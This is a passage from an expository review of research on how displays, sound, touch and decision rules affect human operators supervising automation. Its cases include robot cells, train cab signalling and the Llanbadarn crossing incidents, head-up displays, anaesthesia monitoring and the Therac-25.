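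But people who saw the calculation were no better at rejecting bad advice. With the more reliable aid, they rejected 65 percent of the wrong proposals, compared with 67 percent for people who saw only the final scores. Gegoff and colleagues think that people examine an explanation less closely when the aid is usually right. This is discouraging for the robot cell, where the arm is right far more than 90 percent of the time.

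Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found much the same in two experiments with 73 and 88 students, using an aid that was right 80 percent of the time. In the first, students accepted 92 percent of the aid's good proposals with the fuller display and 88 percent without it. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation in both experiments (d = 0.43 and 0.46). The fuller display did not significantly change how often students rejected bad proposals in either experiment.

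Suppose the aid makes 1,000 proposals, of which 800 are correct and 200 are wrong. At the rates from the first experiment, people would reject 96 correct proposals without the fuller display and 64 with it. They would accept about the same number of wrong ones with or without it. If each proposal were a swing of the robot arm, the display would prevent 32 needless stops but few or no missed stops.

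Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled six of the group's experiments with the same kind of task. On average, the fuller display led to faster decisions, a lower workload and more trust. People accepted more good advice but did not reject more bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid. Their sensitivity, which measures how well they told good advice from bad, rose only because they accepted more good advice. A reader who saw only the sensitivity figure could wrongly conclude that people had become better at catching failures.

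One reason may be that an explanation shows what the automation took into account, while many failures come from what it left out. In these experiments, a thunderstorm that the automation had overlooked appeared on the graph only as a missing symbol, so the participant had to compare the graph with the map to notice it. In the robot cell, the screen might show that the arm is moving at full speed because the grip pressure is normal, and it would show the same thing if the pressure sensor had failed and the casting was slipping.

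### When people choose, and who benefits

Tatasciore and colleagues hoped that people would read an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it, so each student also did 50 missions in which they could choose whether to see the fuller display. They chose it on only 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, even though it took no extra time to appear and did not noticeably clutter the screen. Of the 161 students, 33 never chose it.

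In the first experiment, students chose the fuller display more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate than they were with either fixed display. One weakness of an optional display is that people request it when a case looks hard, but a serious failure may look easy. The operator of the robot cell would have to suspect that the casting was slipping before requesting the fuller display.

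Some operators may also be unable to use the extra information well. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) links the benefit to how well a person can stay focused on relevant information and ignore the rest. The study raises the possibility of selecting or training operators for this ability. If the finding holds up, an average improvement in a display trial could hide operators whom the display does not help. A plant would need to know whether its own operators were among them, especially at the end of a night shift, when anyone's attention is likely to be worse.

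In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide on the same kind of vehicle mission. They used the aid less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25. The fuller display improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from time pressure. Even 12 seconds is several times longer than the robot cell operator would have.

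Explaining an aid to operators before the task adds nothing for them to read during it, which should appeal to designers of sparse displays. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified ship collision task with an imperfect aid. In their first experiment, they told some participants beforehand which features of the situation the aid used for its recommendations. These participants followed the aid more and performed better. As in the Australian experiments, though, the benefit came from following the aid more, so it doesn't show that the explanation helped people catch the aid's mistakes.

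A designer could also show the automation's analysis without a recommendation, so that people have no advice to agree with. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the benefits of transparency depend on giving a recommendation. This question is relevant to the stop control because a moving robot arm does not recommend anything.

### Two meta-analyses

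The Australian results are fairly consistent because the experiments share a task. Pooling studies from different kinds of work is harder, and two attempts in 2023 reached different conclusions. In *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) tried to quantify the benefits so that modellers could use the figures to predict human performance. In the other, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi found little evidence of a general benefit.

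In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023), Rajabiyazdi explains much of the difference in method. Sargent and colleagues drew on 81 studies but did not specify the basis for comparing them. Rajabiyazdi included only the 46 randomised experiments that met a set of criteria, and grouped them by how many types of information the transparent display added. This kept her from averaging an experiment that added one line of text with one that added several panels, but it left few studies in each comparison.

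One of these comparisons covered ten experiments on task performance. Rajabiyazdi writes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that "we cannot conclude" from them that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies. This does not rule out a modest benefit, which ten studies with varied results could easily miss. Eight of the ten used participants with intermediate skill, so the experiments could not show much about experts. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet checked the studies' quality or whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

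She also ran her own experiment, in which 24 chemical engineering students used a machine learning aid to judge the condition of parts in a hydraulic system. The aid presented its reasons as a graph of the most important readings, a set of rules, or both. She found no evidence that presenting the reasons improved performance, trust, workload or the students' decisions about when to rely on the aid.

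Even a clear average benefit would not tell a plant manager what to expect from a new display. Rajabiyazdi uses a prediction interval for this, which estimates the range of effects a new system might have. A common formula is

prediction interval = average effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the uncertainty in the average, τ measures how much the true effect varies from one system to another, and t is about 2.3 for ten studies. To take an invented example, suppose the average effect is 0.3, SE is 0.12 and τ is 0.3. The average is then probably between 0.06 and 0.54, so transparency helps on the whole. But the prediction interval runs from about −0.45 to 1.05, so the next display could do anything from moderate harm to a great deal of good.

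The two meta-analyses may be consistent, because transparency could help on average across a large and mixed collection of studies without reliably helping in any particular design. The reactor experiments also suggest this, since the same researchers studied licensed crews throughout and found a benefit twice, then partial harm.

### From awareness to performance

Many transparency experiments measure situation awareness. The 2026 meta-analysis *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, which covers 265 effect sizes from studies published between 2000 and 2024, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance. Of the seven possible influences on awareness it examined, the type of task had the strongest association with it. A display that improves awareness in one kind of work may therefore do little in another.

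The average correlation of 0.29 that Bakdash and colleagues calculated gives an idea of how much performance might improve. Suppose a new display raises awareness by half a standard deviation, which would be a good result. If awareness affects performance only as strongly as that correlation suggests, performance would rise by

0.29 × 0.5 ≈ 0.15 standard deviations.

Even this assumes that the whole correlation is causal. Some of it probably comes from skilled people being better at both.

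An experiment comparing two separate groups would need about 750 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a small gain. An experiment in which everyone tries both displays would need fewer people, but probably still more than most of these studies had. A small study that finds better awareness but no change in performance may therefore have missed a small performance benefit.

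Operators can learn a great deal about the automation from a transparent display without learning more about the physical process. An operator who knows which step the program has reached, how fast the arm is moving and where it will go next would score well on many awareness questions, but might not know whether the casting is level.

### Judging a proposal and watching a running machine

Much of the best evidence for transparency comes from studies of people who judge proposals. Their task differs in several ways from that of an operator who can stop the automation, and those differences could change the result.

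| | Judging a proposal in the Australian experiments | Watching the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a decision | Each new proposal | Nothing, unless an alarm sounds |
| Time to decide | 12 to 60 seconds | A second or two |
| How often the automation fails | In 10 to 35 percent of cases | Once in 24,000 swings, if a casting slips every ten shifts |
| What happens if the person does nothing | The mission does not go ahead on a decision | The arm keeps moving |

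In the experiments, people know to pay attention when a proposal appears. The only thing measured is then whether they understand the case in front of them, and an on-screen explanation can help with that. The operator of the robot cell, by contrast, first has to notice that something needs judging. Failures are also so common in the experiments that participants have no time to get used to a machine that always works.

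Studies in which participants only watched a robot squad member, an automated wingman or a self-driving car do not show whether seeing more of the automation helps operators catch its failures. The participants did not have to intervene, so they could not miss a necessary stop or make a needless one.

Two of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed come closer to answering this question. Participants supervised several drones, took manual control to steer them away from hazards, and searched for targets. When the display showed what each drone could do and where it was heading, participants had better awareness and a lower workload, and there was some evidence that they began evasive manoeuvres sooner. This is probably the most encouraging result for an operator with a stop control. But some of the added information came as messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed,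 I can follow my flight path". Such a message is partly an alarm, because it tells the operator that a drone needs help and what kind, and the automation can send it only if it has detected the problem.

In another of the studies, by Guznov and colleagues, participants watched a simple robot follow a track and put it back whenever it strayed. The robot reported what it had detected and how it was turning, and in one condition it also reported that it was turning to avoid a collision. The added information increased workload without improving awareness or performance. Participants could already see when the robot had left the track, and knowing why it had turned did not help them put it back.

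## Does a display draw attention away from the physical process?

The reactor crews who had extra displays about their automatic agent missed more deviations in the plant, possibly because the displays drew their attention away from the plant. Railways offer another test of this idea, because engineers have moved signals from the trackside to a screen in the driver's cab. Drivers used to look out of the window to find out whether to stop. With the newer systems they can check the screen, but the people, cars and fallen trees they may have to brake for are still outside. Most of these drivers control the train by hand, so the evidence is more about the effect of a screen than of automation.

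### Signals in the cab

The Cambrian lines in Wales use one such system, the European Train Control System (ETCS), which also brakes the train if the driver goes too far over the speed limit. Naghiyev (2017), in *Human factors of train driving with incab control and automation technology*, recorded the eye movements of British drivers on their normal timetabled routes. Drivers with conventional signals typically concentrated on the track, while those with cab signalling typically concentrated more on the speed information in the cab. However, Naghiyev, Sharples and colleagues (2014), in *Alerts and Alarms in Conventional and ERTMS Train Driving*, found large individual differences in how drivers divided their attention when alerts and alarms sounded, with either type of signalling.

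Train drivers may also look more at the cab display when the signals remain beside the track. Under the German PZB system, drivers still read trackside signals, and equipment on the train applies the brakes if they fail to respond properly. In *The effect of train protection systems on train drivers’ visual attention*, Naumann, Wörle and Dietsch had 20 experienced drivers complete a 30-minute simulated route with and without PZB. With it, drivers looked less at the track and more at the display, compared the two less often, and began braking later. The signals were beside the track in both conditions, so their position cannot explain the change. Drivers may have watched the display because the system would stop the train if they made a mistake, or they may have relied on the system to catch mistakes. However, another German simulator study compared the same two conditions, also with 20 drivers,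 and found no difference in attention.

Schackmann and Bosch (2024), in *Automated Detection of Train Drivers’ Head Movements*, used a camera to track drivers' heads and compared ETCS cab signalling with PZB. With ETCS, drivers did not hold their heads significantly lower, but they turned them less to the right, where German signals stand. Drivers can glance down at a screen without moving their heads, so the method may have missed some shifts in gaze. The 25 drivers also rated their familiarity with ETCS at only about two out of ten. Looking less to the right could make drivers slower to see someone standing there, but it could also give them more time to watch the left side of the track.

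In an American study, *Moving Map Displays*, Young, Isaacs and colleagues (2016) gave half of 16 licensed locomotive engineers a tablet that showed the train's position on a map, with the signals, crossings and speed restrictions ahead. The other half had a paper chart. The engineers with the tablet looked out of the front window about 42 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those with paper.

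Time spent looking at the map can't explain the ten-percentage-point difference in how much the two groups looked outside. The engineers with the tablet looked at it less than 4 percent of the time, about the same share as the other group spent looking down at the table where the paper chart lay. The map might have led engineers to check other instruments more often, or the groups might have differed anyway, since each had only six engineers.

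### Do drivers who look away notice less?

In the American study, both groups of engineers faced ten events on each trip, including a vehicle on the track, a trespasser and a signal that changed to red. The engineers with the moving map handled 77.5 percent of events correctly and those with paper 73.7 percent, not counting two events in which they had to remember not to sound the horn. The difference was not significant (p = 0.412). Looking outside less did not measurably worsen performance, but many of the events tested memory for instructions or attention to the radio, not whether the engineer was watching the track.

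Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, measured detection more directly. They had 43 professional drivers sound the horn as soon as they saw a coloured cube, which appeared 800 metres ahead on or near the track. Reactions were 7 percent faster with ETCS than with PZB, although the researchers had expected the demands of the ETCS screen to slow them. The difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from about 21 percent faster to 9 percent slower, so a large delay is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

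Drivers reacted 47 percent faster when they drove on sight, which means at no more than 40 km/h and without relying on signals to show that the track was clear. This suggests that people notice more when watching the track is their main job. But on-sight driving always came last, after the drivers had practised spotting cubes for two sessions, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

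The comparison between signalling systems has weaknesses too. Each system was tested on a different route, and the cubes may have been easier to see on some routes. All the participants knew that cubes would appear, whereas a real driver may go months without meeting anything on the track. The 25 drivers in one of the two simulators also appear to be the people whose head movements Schackmann and Bosch analysed. The cubes shown to these drivers always appeared in the middle of the track, so the test would not have detected any harm from looking less to the side.

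Automating train driving may harm drivers' vigilance more than adding a display to the cab. In *Level of automation effects on train driver vigilance*, drivers had to detect a signal failure, either in the first ten minutes or after an hour. Drivers with an autopilot were the least vigilant, and only their vigilance showed signs of declining over time. Among those who drove manually, drivers with cab signalling tended to be more vigilant than those without it. These differences were mostly trends, but they suggest that a display in the cab doesn't always make a driver less alert.

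### The level crossing at Llanbadarn

The best-documented evidence against the cab display comes from an incident on the Cambrian lines, six years before signallers there lost the speed restrictions. RAIB's *Incident at Llanbadarn Automatic Barrier Crossing (Locally Monitored), near Aberystwyth* (2012) describes a passenger train running onto a busy road while the barriers were up.

An approaching train triggers the barriers at the Llanbadarn crossing automatically, but the driver has to check that they have worked. A light beside the crossing flashes red until the warning lights for road traffic are on and the barriers have started to come down, then flashes white. If the light is still red when the train reaches a board 257 metres before it, the driver must start braking. The new cab signalling was not connected to the crossing, so the screen could show permission to run all the way to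 the next station while cars were still driving over the track. The driver could detect this danger only by looking outside.

On the evening of 19 June 2011, a train left Aberystwyth late after the signaller had unnecessarily told the driver to restart its signalling equipment. A timer that allowed a crossing ahead to operate ran out nine seconds before the train reached the trigger point, so the barriers stayed up. The driver did not know this. He had just finished a brake test, which required him to reach 65 km/h, slow by 15 km/h and speed up again, and he was watching the speedometer needle on the screen climb towards the mark for the maximum permitted speed.

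| Seconds from the board | What happened |
|---|---|
| −17 | The train reached the trigger point, but the crossing did not respond |
| −6 | The light should have changed to white by now |
| −2 | The needle neared the mark at 65 km/h, and the driver adjusted the power |
| 0 | The train passed the board |
| +1 | The driver looked up and saw the red light and the raised barriers |
| +4 | He applied the brakes |
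| +19 | The train ran onto the crossing at about 25 km/h |

The train stopped with its front 31 metres past the crossing. Nobody was on the road at that point. RAIB calculated that the train would have stopped 46 metres short of the crossing if the driver had braked at the board.

The driver could see the light from about 950 metres away, but red was normal for most of that distance. It became a warning only when it failed to change, about six seconds before he reached the board. In Senders's sampling model, he needed to look at the light once during those six seconds, but he was watching the needle. A moving needle also attracts glances in a way that an unchanging light does not.

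The driver had good reason to watch the speedometer. The system sounded a warning at 3 km/h over the limit and applied the brakes at 5 km/h over, and this kind of train responds slowly to its controls. After he went 3 km/h too fast in 2009, his employer gave him further training and monitoring. The older equipment did not check speed continuously. The display therefore drew his attention partly because of the penalty for speeding, and a plainer speedometer with the same penalty might have drawn it just as well.

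RAIB concluded that concentrating on the screen had distracted the driver. It recommended training to discourage a "head down" style of driving, but its first recommendation was an engineered safeguard to reduce the risk of trains passing over crossings of this kind that have not operated. One option would be to connect the crossing to the signalling, so that a train would not normally get permission to cross until the crossing was closed to road traffic. RAIB judged that this would have prevented the incident. Like the automatic trip in the robot cell, it would remove the need for the driver to notice anything in those six seconds.

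Network Rail, which owns the track, had warned in a 2004 assessment that concentrating on the cab display could make drivers less observant of lights beside the line. An industry standard required the connection, but Network Rail obtained an exemption in 2009, mainly on grounds of cost. After the incident, the train operator made a cheaper change, letting drivers leaving Aberystwyth do a much gentler brake test so that they could finish adjusting their speed before they had to watch the light.

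### The same mistake without the screen

In the ten years before the 2011 incident, when the cab had no such display, trains ran through the same crossing with the barriers up four times. RAIB's *Near miss at Llanbadarn Automatic Barrier Crossing (Locally Monitored), near Aberystwyth* (2009) describes the most dangerous of these. On 21 October 2008, technicians had disconnected the crossing for tests and reconnected it too late for an approaching train to trigger it. The driver passed the board at about 72 km/h with the light flashing red, and did not brake for another 9.7 seconds. The train missed a lorry carrying liquefied petroleum gas by about two metres.

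That driver had learned to expect the light to turn white after he passed the board, because the lights at two other crossings on the line changed that late. RAIB thought that tiredness and the presence of two other drivers in the cab might also have contributed. He had no speed mark to stare at, and he apparently misinterpreted what he saw. The industry's investigators blamed the earlier incidents on a driver's lapse in concentration (2001), announcements by the conductor (2005) and a late reaction to the red light (2007).

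In June 2013, a passenger train at Butterswood in North Lincolnshire passed over the same type of crossing with the barriers raised and narrowly missed a car. The line had conventional signals, so something other than a signalling screen can distract or mislead train drivers at these crossings.

The record at Llanbadarn still gives some grounds for suspicion. The 2011 incident came 12 weeks after the new signalling went into full service. From 1999 until then, the crossing had had four such incidents, or about one every three years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any period of 12 weeks would be

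1 − e^(−0.33 × 0.23) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percent. That is unusual, but not unusual enough to convict the display on a single event.

The new system also gave drivers more chances to make the mistake. Delays while the equipment restarted often caused the timer to run out, so trains more often met a red light at a crossing that had not operated. Witnesses told RAIB that drivers had stopped in time on several such occasions since March 2011. Those drivers had the same display. The display probably contributed to the 2011 incident by distracting the driver when they needed to watch the light, but in all the incidents safety depended on one person noticing that a light had not changed.

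### Information in the line of sight

An obvious way to spare a driver from looking down is to put the information on the window. A head-up display does this for pilots by reflecting symbols off a sheet of glass, so that speed, height and flight path appear over the view ahead. In Senders's terms it should be ideal, since a pilot could take in both the instruments and the runway in a single look.

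In a 1980 NASA simulator study, *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, eight airline pilots flew 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments, in poor visibility, turbulence and shifting winds. The pilots kept closer to the correct path with the head-up display. But when an unexpected obstacle appeared on the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the display, compared with 1.75 seconds without it. Two of the pilots never saw the obstacle when they were using the display.

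An airliner landing at 250 km/h covers about 165 metres in the extra 2.4 seconds. The study had only eight pilots, so the size of the delay is very uncertain, and an average response time cannot properly represent the two who never responded. Airline pilots of the time also probably had little experience with such displays. Even so, it is striking that pilots could miss something on the runway while their eyes were pointed at it.

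Later experiments suggested a reason. The symbols on the glass move together, and differently from the scene behind them, so the visual system tends to treat them as a separate object. People then have difficulty attending to the symbols and the scene at the same time. In experiments at NASA in the 1990s, David Foyle, Robert McCann and colleagues had people fly a simulated aircraft along a path marked on the ground while holding a set height. Showing the height as a number over the scene helped people hold it but made them follow the path less accurately. Moving the number further from the path removed this loss of accuracy. If the distance between the two were the whole problem, moving the number away should have made people less accurate. Having to move their eyes may have prompted people to shift their attention as well.

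The researchers then drew the height information as if it stood on the ground beside the path, like a row of billboards, so that it grew and moved with the landscape as the aircraft approached. People could then use it without following the path less accurately.

Pilots can still be slower to react to unexpected events when symbols are tied to the scene. Wickens and Jeffry Long gave pilots a runway outline that lay over the real runway. The outline helped them fly the approach, but pilots using head-up symbols were slower to react when another aircraft unexpectedly moved onto the runway. A 1998 meta-analysis by Wickens and two colleagues similarly found that head-up displays generally helped pilots stay on course and detect expected events, but could slow their response to unexpected ones.

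In the robot cell, a grip-pressure reading displayed on the window might draw the operator's attention away from the casting behind it. A line that followed the casting and showed the correct angle would be better, because the operator would have to look at the casting to use it. The line would help the operator notice slips, which they are expecting. It might not help them notice a technician climbing over the fence, and could even make them slower to do so.

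### Head-mounted displays in the operating theatre

Anaesthetists also have to divide their attention between the patient, the surgeon and a monitor of the patient's vital signs, which is often behind them or off to one side. A head-mounted display keeps the vital signs in front of the anaesthetist's eye wherever they turn.

David Liu, Penelope Sanderson and colleagues tested a head-mounted display during real operations in a study published in 2010. Six anaesthetists each handled six short operations, half with the head-mounted display added to the usual monitor and half with the monitor alone. The researchers used video to work out where the anaesthetists were looking.

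| Share of time spent looking at | With head-mounted display | Monitor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and surgical field | 55.9% | 51.5% |
| Anaesthesia workstation | 21.0% | 25.3% |

The display therefore moved a little over four percent of the anaesthetists' time from the equipment to the patient, or about 80 seconds in a 30-minute operation. Both differences were statistically significant, but the study did not test whether anyone noticed a problem sooner.

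The same group had studied event detection in simulators the year before. In the first experiment, 12 anaesthetists moved freely around a simulated operating theatre while 24 events occurred on the monitor or in the room. They again looked more towards the patient when wearing the display, but they did not detect more events or detect them faster. In the second experiment, another 12 performed a difficult procedure that occupied their hands and eyes. With the display, they detected two of the four types of event faster and one more slowly.

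The benefit of a head-mounted display seems to depend on whether the wearer could otherwise look at the monitor. Anaesthetists can gain a good deal from it when a procedure keeps them from turning round, but little when they are free to turn. It would save the operator beside the robot cell only a small eye movement, because the screen is next to the window. The anaesthetists looked towards the patient for longer with the display, but they were also using it to follow the monitor, and may have been reading the numbers, which appeared in the same direction as the patient.

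### Sound

Sound can give supervisors information without making them look away from the process. Operating theatres have long used a device that beeps with each heartbeat and lowers its pitch as the oxygen in the patient's blood falls. An experienced anaesthetist can hear a drop while looking at something else. Unlike an alarm, the sound continues when nothing is wrong, so the listener can notice a gradual change before any reading crosses a limit.

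Sanderson and colleagues extended the idea to breathing and blood pressure. Their breathing sound follows each breath in and out, with loudness showing its volume and pitch showing its carbon dioxide level. In a 2008 simulator study, 16 anaesthetists supervised a junior doctor, played by an actor, while busy with a reading task. This is closer to the stop-control problem than most display experiments are, because the participants were watching someone else's work and had to speak up when the patient was at risk.

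| What the anaesthetists had | Events detected |
|---|---|
| Usual monitor with heartbeat tone | 52% |
| Added head-mounted display | 75% |
| Added sounds | 90% |
| Added sounds and head-mounted display | 92% |

Only the two conditions with added sounds were significantly better than the usual monitor. The head-mounted display may also have helped, but 16 participants were too few to establish this. Participants rated monitoring as easier with either the sounds or the head-mounted display, so their ratings would not have shown which worked better. When they detected an event, they took about the same time in every condition.

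This strongly supports using sound when the eyes are busy elsewhere, but it is less clear whether the benefit would last a whole shift. Each simulated case lasted 22 minutes, and people may stop noticing a sound that has gone on unchanged for hours. Operating theatres and factories are also noisy, and several continuous sounds would soon interfere with one another. Like a screen, a sound conveys only what its designer chose to represent.

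Operators can monitor some processes by ear. A robot arm that is straining or gripping badly may sound different from one working normally, and an operator beside the fence can hear the difference without new equipment. Soundproofing the operator's booth, as at the paper mill Norman mentioned, would remove that information. A microphone inside the fence might help the operator more than another panel on the screen.

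### Touch

Haptic displays, which convey information through force, movement or vibration, can work in a similar way. One kind lets the operator feel the machine's commands. In 2005 Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie described a driving simulator in which an automatic system steered through a motor attached to the steering wheel. Drivers kept their hands on the wheel, so they could feel the automation steering and push against it if they disagreed.

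With this help, the 11 participants followed the lane at least 30 percent better, although some of that improvement came from the motor itself. When they also had to respond to tones, they did so 18 milliseconds faster, which is too small a gain to matter much. The more interesting result is that they needed to look at the road 29 percent less, but this could be dangerous if it led drivers to look elsewhere.

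A control that moves with the automation, such as the control wheel in Norman's fuel-leak case, is useless to an operator who is not holding it. Operators who supervise for hours are unlikely to keep holding a control they don't need to operate.

A display that copies the commands also has the same fault as the light at Three Mile Island. In the robot cell, a small lever that followed the arm's programmed movements would feel normal while the casting slipped, because the arm would still be following its program correctly. A lever that transmitted the force measured in the gripper would be more useful, since a slip might change what the operator felt.

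### Looking without noticing

Eye tracking is convenient for comparing displays, but it measures only where people look. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. In an experiment published in 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for small growths in lung scans. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

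The radiologists were experts doing familiar work, with no extra display competing for their attention, but they were looking for something else. The pilots may have missed the obstacle for the same reason, since they were using the view ahead to stay on course, not to search the runway. An operator checking the arm's speed through the window could miss a tilted casting in the same way. Telling operators what kinds of failure to look for should help them catch those failures, but may make them less likely to notice others.

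People can also see a warning without acting on its meaning. *Gaze direction and driving behavior of drivers at level crossings* reports that every car driver looked at some part of the warning equipment at two level crossings, but only a third then checked the rails for a train. Measuring only whether drivers looked at the warning would have missed this. In other tests, drivers of automated cars watched a hazard ahead and still crashed into it.

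Researchers testing a new display therefore need to include failures in the physical process that participants don't expect, preferably some that the display does not show, and count the failures that participants respond to. Such a trial is harder to run than an eye-tracking study because a failure fully surprises each person only once. The NASA study had this difficulty with eight pilots, and a trial large enough to detect a modest effect might need hundreds of participants. Researchers can record thousands of glances from one driver in an afternoon, which is probably one reason they know much more about where people look than about which failures they miss.

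## Does information get the stop control used in time?

An operator who sees a failure still has to decide whether the evidence justifies a stop, and reading the display uses up some of the time left to act.

### How much evidence justifies a stop

Signal detection theory shows how strict the operator's response criterion should be, once someone has put a cost on each kind of error. Stopping is cheaper on average when

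P(danger | evidence) × cost of a missed stop > P(safe | evidence) × cost of a needless stop

where P(danger | evidence) is the probability of danger given what the operator has seen. It depends on how common danger is and on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence appears in dangerous swings than in safe ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger before the evidence, multiplied by this ratio, give the odds afterwards. Rearranging the inequality produces the stopping rule:

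stop if likelihood ratio > (cost of a needless stop / cost of a missed stop) × odds against danger

Suppose that one swing in 10,000 is dangerous and that a missed stop is as bad as 500 needless ones. The odds against danger are 9,999 to 1, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed 9,999 / 500, or about 20, to justify a stop.

Suppose the operator sees the casting tilt in 80 percent of dangerous swings and in 10 percent of safe ones, when the arm is only taking a fresh grip. A tilt is then 80 / 10 = 8 times as likely in a dangerous swing as in a safe one, which is not enough to justify a stop. If the grip pressure shown on the screen is an equally good cue, and its errors are independent of the tilt's, the two cues together give a ratio of 8 × 8 = 64, and the operator should stop. The table compares four policies over a million swings, with losses expressed as an equivalent number of needless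 stops.

| Policy | Correct stops | Missed stops | Needless stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Stop on a tilt alone | 80 | 20 | 99,990 | 109,990 |
| Stop on either cue | 96 | 4 | 189,981 | 191,981 |
| Stop only on both cues | 64 | 36 | 9,999 | 27,999 |

Stopping only when both cues are present is the policy with the smallest total loss, although it misses more than a third of the dangerous swings and produces about 156 needless stops for each correct one. An operator should still follow it, because 156 needless stops cause less loss than one missed stop.

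In the robot cell, this would mean 24 needless stops in each shift of 2,400 swings, and one correct stop every six or seven shifts. A manager reading the log would probably conclude that the operator was nervous. A plant that refuses to accept those stops is in effect treating one missed stop as less serious than 156 needless ones, and it should either say so openly or find better cues.

More information helps only if it can change the decision. If a pressure reading and a warning message come from the same sensor, they will appear together, and the ratio stays at 8 however many warnings the screen shows. The extra warnings may make the operator feel much surer, even though they add no evidence.

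Reassuring information also changes the ratio. A cue with the rates above is absent in 20 percent of dangerous swings and 90 percent of safe ones, so its absence has a ratio of about 0.22. Suppose the operator sees a tilt and hears a scrape, which together give 64, but the pressure reading is normal. The combined ratio is then about 14, and the operator should let the arm run. This is sound advice if the pressure sensor works, but if it has failed, the operator gives up a correct stop because of a false reading.

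### When checking takes too long

So far, using the evidence has taken no time. Now suppose that a slipping casting flies off between one and two seconds after it starts to tilt, with every moment in that range equally likely. An operator who reacts to the tilt alone can always halt the arm in time, because doing so takes at most one second.

Glancing at the screen to check the pressure adds half a second, so half of the stops come too late. Late stops are worthless, so the effective ratio for the two cues drops from 64 to 32, which is still above the break-even ratio of 20. If the check takes 0.8 seconds, only a fifth of the stops are in time and the ratio drops to about 13. The operator would then do better never to stop than to check both cues first. The two policies are equally good when the check takes about 0.7 seconds.

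In a process this fast, the operator may have no good policy, because one cue is too weak to act on and checking both takes too long. The designer could put the pressure reading where the operator is already looking, or connect both cues to an automatic trip. A reactor crew with several minutes to respond has ample time to read another gauge, which may be one reason Lau and colleagues found that fuller displays helped in slow-moving faults.

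People also take time to respond to an alarm. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) measured this time with a simulation of a ship that a computer holds in position at sea. Twenty-two students monitored nine readings, such as wind strength and thruster power. When an alarm sounded, they chose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship.

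Students who had been watching took about 15 seconds to choose correctly, and those who had spent the previous two minutes on another task took about 25. The researchers point out that an operator often doesn't have this extra time when an oil platform starts driving itself off position towards another platform.

They also tested arrows that marked recently changed readings. After an interruption, the arrows raised the share of correct responses from 58 to 78 percent and saved about two and a half seconds. Students who had been watching all along scored lower with the arrows (70 percent against 80), but the difference was not significant. A summary of recent changes therefore seems most useful to someone returning to the screen.

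The students had to compare the readings with a table of rules, which takes much longer than pressing a button. Experienced operators would presumably be faster, but it is still optimistic for designers to expect them to make a considered decision within two seconds of an alarm.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle

Some people fail to stop even when they are looking straight at the danger and have little to read. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor and colleagues, describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to act to avoid it.

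*Automation Expectation Mismatch* reports that 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed with their eyes on the object. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their responsibility as drivers. Requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded. Some drivers without that requirement hit the object without ever taking hold of the wheel. All the drivers who crashed trusted the automation highly.

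Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations, saying that they saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act. In terms of the stopping rule, these drivers were in danger only if there was an obstacle and the car would not avoid it. They could be certain of the obstacle, but half an hour of faultless driving gave them little reason to expect the car to fail. A driver who believes that the car handles 999 obstacles out of 1,000 would put the chance of danger at 1 in 1,000, even with the obstacle in full view.

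The driver's best evidence that the car will not brake for an object is that it has not started braking, and by the time this is clear there may be no room left to stop. A display could show earlier whether the car had detected the object, but the driver would have to look at the display and notice that the object was missing from it while approaching at speed.

The 28 percent figure comes from 76 drivers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 39 percent. Drivers on a test track may also assume that the researchers would not let them hit anything dangerous, though drivers on public roads may similarly expect the manufacturer to protect them. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either avoid relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system only assists an active driver.

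### A key to proceed

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, often stopped itself, so its operators had to decide whether to restart it rather than whether to stop it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 from the only eleven machines ever installed. An earlier model had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that did not depend on the computer. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, relied on software for much of this protection.

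On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, entered "x" for X-rays out of habit, corrected it to "e" for electrons, and started the treatment. She made the correction so quickly that it triggered a software fault, which left the machine wrongly set up. The machine soon shut down, and the console showed "Malfunction 54" and a low-priority pause. The dose display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units requested. The operator pressed P, for "proceed", and the machine fired again.

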